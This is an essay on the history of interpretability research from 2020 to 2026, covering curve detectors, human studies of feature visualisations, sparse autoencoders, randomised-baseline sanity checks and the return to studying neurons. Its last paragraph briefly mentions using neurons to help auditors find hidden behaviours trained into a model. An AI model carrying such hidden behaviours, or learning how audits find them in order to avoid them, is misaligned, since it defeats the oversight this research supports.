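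Both groups appealed to falsifiability, but at different scales. Olah and colleagues called claims about circuits "very much falsifiable", because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. They accepted that such claims cover much less than claims about a whole model's behaviour, but hoped researchers could eventually build from the smaller claims to the larger ones. They also promised to test their account of a circuit for detecting dogs' heads in a later article, by editing the circuit's weights.

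They also defended qualitative work. They wrote that microscopes attracted little scientific interest for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and it changed biology. The comparison shows that a qualitative finding can be important, but it doesn't help distinguish an important finding from a mistake. Leavitt and Morcos considered proof that something exists a weak result unless there is strong prior evidence against it. In 2020 many researchers doubted that networks contained meaningful features, so showing that even one family of them existed was worth more than that standard suggests.

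*Zoom In* was also more cautious about single neurons than its critics implied. Leavitt and Morcos cited it as proposing single-unit selectivity as a building block for understanding networks, but Olah and colleagues had defined a feature as a direction, which is often but not always a single neuron. They described neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, as a major challenge to their programme. In one example, a layer contained a clear car detector, but the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

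Their third claim, that the same features form in different networks, had the least support. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks and in some trained on photographs of places, but they called this evidence anecdotal and said they had not yet compared networks systematically.

*Curve Detectors*, a follow-up from 2020, supplied some of the missing numbers. Nick Cammarata, one of its authors, sorted more than 800 images by hand according to whether they contained a curve of the right orientation, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. His labels matched the activations well when the activations were high. But very few of the images that activate the unit do so strongly. The researchers therefore multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, so that activations of 500 count as much in total as activations of 50 that are ten times as common.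 By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity.

The researchers attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and noise. They supported this with visualisations that seemed to reveal faint curves Cammarata had missed, and suggested that in those cases the unit was a "superhuman curve detector". They may be right, but if a disagreement between the unit and the human labels can count as the human's mistake, the labels can no longer refute the claim that the unit detects curves. Having several people independently label the disputed images would have been more convincing.

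The experiments with artificial curves were better controlled. Some simple drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference. The experiments also exposed a weakness, as tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes altered the response dramatically. The article mentions editing circuits as a research technique, but does not report measuring how removing the curve detectors affected the network's accuracy.

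In January 2021, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) described the handmade version in full. The researchers tested it on artificial curves of many sizes and orientations, and its responses approximated those of InceptionV1. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) took the match as evidence that the researchers had correctly identified the parts of the original circuit and how they fit together.

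Building a working copy is a demanding test of understanding, and it could have failed. Its success shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect simple curves. But a copy that behaves similarly might work differently inside, and this one handled colours and textures less well than the original, so the explanation was incomplete. The test also differed somewhat from the one *Zoom In* had described, which was to predict the effect of changing weights in the original network.

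Later work on the same network also supported the idea that features need not be single neurons. *Curve Detectors* had noted gaps in the orientations that the curve neurons covered. Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once, and found additional curve detectors that fill some of those gaps. Deleting only the ten known curve neurons would therefore have left part of the network's curve detection intact.

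### Two versions and the first responses

Leavitt and Morcos also presented the paper at a NeurIPS 2020 workshop on retrospectives and surveys of machine learning. The workshop version makes the same argument in mostly the same words, with the authors' names in the opposite order. In it, Leavitt and Morcos repeat their criticism that many single-neuron methods rest solely on visualisation or qualitative properties, but they omit the list of citations, which had included *Zoom In*. The criticism is therefore harder to check, because readers cannot tell which studies it refers to.

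The other notable change concerns saliency maps. Sundararajan and colleagues had required saliency methods to give identical maps for any two networks with identical outputs, a property called implementation invariance. In the preprint, Leavitt and Morcos treated this property as necessary for every saliency method. In the workshop version, they pointed out that two networks can reach the same outputs by different internal routes, and that a researcher studying those routes would want the maps to differ. They asked only that researchers establish whether a method has the property. The revision matters for work like *Zoom In*, which aims to find out what happens inside a network.

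Meanwhile, some readers judged the curve research by other standards and admired it. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, reviewed it in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021 and praised its thoroughness. He was most impressed that one of the researchers had set about 50,000 parameters without looking at the original network and produced a working curve detector, which he called a powerful validation of that person's understanding. He also cautioned that 50,000 parameters is far fewer than the billions in a large language model. Shah did not discuss whether InceptionV1 needs its curve detectors to classify images, which Leavitt and Morcos would have wanted to know first.

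Morcos presented the argument in June 2021 in a tutorial at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. His slides gave more space than the paper had to evidence that single neurons matter. He cited Zhou and colleagues' finding that deleting selective units damages performance on particular classes, and *GAN Dissection* as evidence that individual interpretable units can change what a network does. He still closed by advising researchers to focus on properties that exist across neurons, arguing that the properties of single units do not reliably extend to whole populations. The added studies better fit the narrower conclusion that some single units have large effects on particular outputs, but a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy.

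## What later interpretability research tested and left untested, 2021 to 2026

Leavitt and Morcos had criticised researchers for offering explanations meant for people without checking whether the explanations helped anyone. Later in 2021, a group based mainly in Tübingen tested this for feature visualisation.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Olah and colleagues had preferred computed images to photographs because computed images help isolate what causes a unit to fire. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) turned this into a prediction that someone who knows what causes a unit to fire should be able to tell how hiding part of an image will affect the unit.

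They took photographs that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, covering a different square patch in each copy. One patch lowered the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants studied nine reference images for the unit, then chose the copy that would still activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study used 323 crowd workers, and in the main experiment each saw one kind of reference image or none.

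The workers chose correctly 67% of the time with feature visualisations (68% in the abstract). They scored 66% to 67% with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and feature visualisations, and 60% with no reference images. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored 73% with photographs and 69% with feature visualisations. Always picking the copy that hid less of the main object, a rule that uses no information about the unit, scored 63%.

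Feature visualisations therefore helped a little, but they showed no advantage over photographs. The test was limited because a square patch rarely covers exactly the feature that matters, and because accuracy varied widely between units. It also measured only whether people could predict a unit's activation, not whether the unit affects the network's classifications.

Zimmermann and colleagues cited Leavitt and Morcos and wrote that their finding reinforced the importance of testing falsifiable hypotheses. But they said the idea for the experiment came from reviewers' and audiences' comments on their previous study, which had also found photographs more helpful than computed images.

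In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel published a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They wrote that they were attempting the kind of falsifiable testing Leavitt and Morcos had called for. They tested the hope that larger networks would have units that are easier to interpret, since having more units reduces the need for each one to serve several purposes. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images.

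Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. When the reference images were photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the most recent designs were slightly harder to interpret. Computed images were again less helpful than photographs.

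The 80% figure overstates how interpretable the units are, because the two new photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least in the ImageNet set. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme pairs.

### From neurons to directions

Leavitt and Morcos had also recommended studying distributed representations instead of single neurons. Much of the field did so, but the usual account of this shift starts with polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, as the cat-and-car neuron in *Zoom In* does. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Under superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

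In symbols, a layer's activity x is a sum of feature directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here m is larger than the number of neurons, and nearly all the strengths a are zero for any given input.

Two neurons can represent three features in this way if the directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring the activity along each direction gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU removes the negative values. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the measurement for each is only 0.5, so the scheme works well only when features rarely occur together. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because each one helps represent several features.

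Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the directions. An encoder converts a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activity. In the simplest version, training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents, so that only a few are active at once. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, a typical autoencoder turns 2,304 numbers into 73,728 latents, of which perhaps 160 are active on a given token (a word or part of a word).

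Separate evidence suggests that neurons can be a poor choice of directions to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. Explanations based on the components were more complete and easier to interpret. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that AlexNet's units are easier to name than random directions, because principal components are not random.

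Changing the unit of analysis from neurons to latents did not remove the other problems Leavitt and Morcos had described. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, just as they had labelled neurons from photographs. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, they now use a language model to write a description of each one. The model then tries to predict from the description where the latent will be active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the latent's interpretability score. This gives researchers a number, as Leavitt and Morcos wanted, but the number means little without a comparison.

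### Trained networks against random ones

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They randomized every weight in some copies, but in others they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a further control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

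For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 latents and scored the descriptions of them. In many settings, random and trained models had similar scores, while the noise control's scores stayed near chance. The gap between random and trained models was clearer for the smallest models and narrowed with model size.

A random network may do well because text already has a sparse structure. If the input is a sum of a few features out of many, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same few active features pointing in new directions. Heap and colleagues showed this for a single multiplication and found signs that it extends to small random networks, but left open whether it explains their main result.

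The latents did differ in what they responded to. In random models they tended to fire on one or a handful of tokens at every depth, while in trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe and scores well even if the network has learned nothing. The study therefore undermines the average score as evidence of learned features, but it is not evidence against the features themselves.

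The reasoning is the same as in the randomisation tests for saliency maps. Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues for it and do not cite Leavitt and Morcos.

A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They cite neither of the earlier papers, although their title echoes that of Adebayo and colleagues.

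The first test used artificial data with 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct a layer's activity quite well from the wrong features.

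### A causal test and its control

Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues used standard tests, including a causal one. The causal test is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one input to another and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

Suppose a researcher claims that certain latents represent the country a city is in. To test this, the researcher runs the model on a sentence about Paris but replaces those latents with their values from a sentence about Tokyo. If the claim is right, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still write that people in Paris speak French. If the language changes too, the latents carry more than the country and the claim fails. The editing score averages success at changing the country and at preserving the language.

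Korznikov and colleagues compared a fully trained autoencoder with three restricted versions. In one, each latent's direction in the decoder stayed at its random starting value. In another, the directions could move up to about 37 degrees from where they started. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. The table gives average results over three training runs for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. "Concept detection" is how accurately a single well-chosen latent identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing gives 0.50.

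| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues concluded that their restricted versions match fully trained autoencoders, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for concept detection and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different restricted versions, and no single one in the table achieves both. Across all the models and layers they tested, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

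The version that did best at editing is only partly random. A direction that can move 37 degrees can combine 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of a learned one. It can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, far above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions (identical directions would have a similarity of 1). The version with truly random directions scored much worse at editing.

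The remaining result is still awkward for the field, because an autoencoder with random directions detected concepts almost as well as a trained one. This is probably because some of its 73,728 latents will match any given concept by chance. A high score for a few selected latents therefore means little unless researchers also report the score for an autoencoder of the same size with random directions.

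In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote that causal and mechanistic approaches come closer to the standard Leavitt and Morcos set in 2020, because they more often produce hypotheses that are "weakly to moderately falsifiable". They also found that many current interpretations fall short of what is needed to repair a model.

They gave three reasons. Intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours, the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour with no principled way to choose between them. In one of their examples, researchers had used chat-formatted text to find a feature linked to a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

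Another of their examples, an invented one, shows how a causal test can succeed without establishing what a neuron represents. In it, every doctor in a translation model's training data is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine Spanish word might represent "doctor" or "male", and switching it off changes the output either way. Only new sentences that separate gender from profession, such as one about a male teacher, can show whether the model is inferring gender from profession.

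Most of the failures that Lee and colleagues describe come from steering with sparse autoencoders, which tries to change a model's behaviour by turning features up or down, so they are weaker evidence about other causal methods. The paper also describes a success, in which researchers used features related to regular expressions, a notation for matching text patterns, to improve a model's code on tasks that needed them.

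### The return to neurons

Some researchers returned to studying neurons while others tested autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer most like a classic neural network, provide as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. They used the neuron basis to trace circuits directly.

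The most ambitious claim came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and the curve detectors and was now at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that the best-known examples of superposition had been misinterpreted. In *Zoom In*'s example, a car signal was spread over dog neurons and later neurons were supposed to recover it, but Cammarata wrote that none of them reads that combination. He blamed the design of InceptionV1 for most of the difficulty in interpreting its last layer. When he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

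Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range, and the two are counted separately because they can mean different things. About 7% of poles have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most lenient measure.

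The 90% figure measures how readable the neurons are, not how much a model depends on each one. It also varies with how the auditor treats weak activations and what counts as a single function. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the number a rough guide. His explanation of why functions share a neuron makes the claim harder to refute. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", and treats these changes as natural extensions of a single function. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often fired when the next word was "boat".

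Those explanations may be correct, but if an auditor who finds a response that seems unrelated can keep looking until they find a connection, few neurons will ever count against the theory. As with *Curve Detectors*, independent raters would make the test stronger, and so would defining "related" in advance.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by Cammarata's colleagues, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This is causal evidence that few neurons matter at a time, but it doesn't show whether anyone can interpret them.

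Another of their experiments addressed both questions together. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to guess the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers then replaced the real neuron with these guesses. In the range where neurons fire strongly, the guesses undid 73% of the reversible damage from deleting the neuron. Guesses from a description that captured only the neuron's appearance, and not the behaviour that the rest of the model relies on, should have undone much less.

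This comes nearer to what Leavitt and Morcos asked for than labelling does, because the harm from a wrong description can be measured. The descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but that figure is less impressive because the comparison was with random text, which seldom resembles a neuron's topic. Like the earlier deletion studies, these experiments cannot show that a model has to learn such neurons to perform well.

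In a LessWrong reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai questioned how far the sparsity result extends. The reply measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the loss within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

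Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could follow 286,000 of them at once. The comparison somewhat disadvantages large models, though. They start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit allows them a smaller absolute increase.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, revisited the old objections in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But in both cases it promotes the name "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

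They also switched neurons off to see which ones a model uses to recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The information was distributed across neurons that were still individually readable, whereas Leavitt and Morcos had largely treated selective neurons and distributed representations as alternatives. The result weakens their broader advice to shift attention away from single neurons, but it does not conflict with their 2020 training experiments, which concerned class selectivity in image networks.

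An explanation can pass tests like these and still be of little practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with safety researchers' existing tools. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful where no labels exist, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model.
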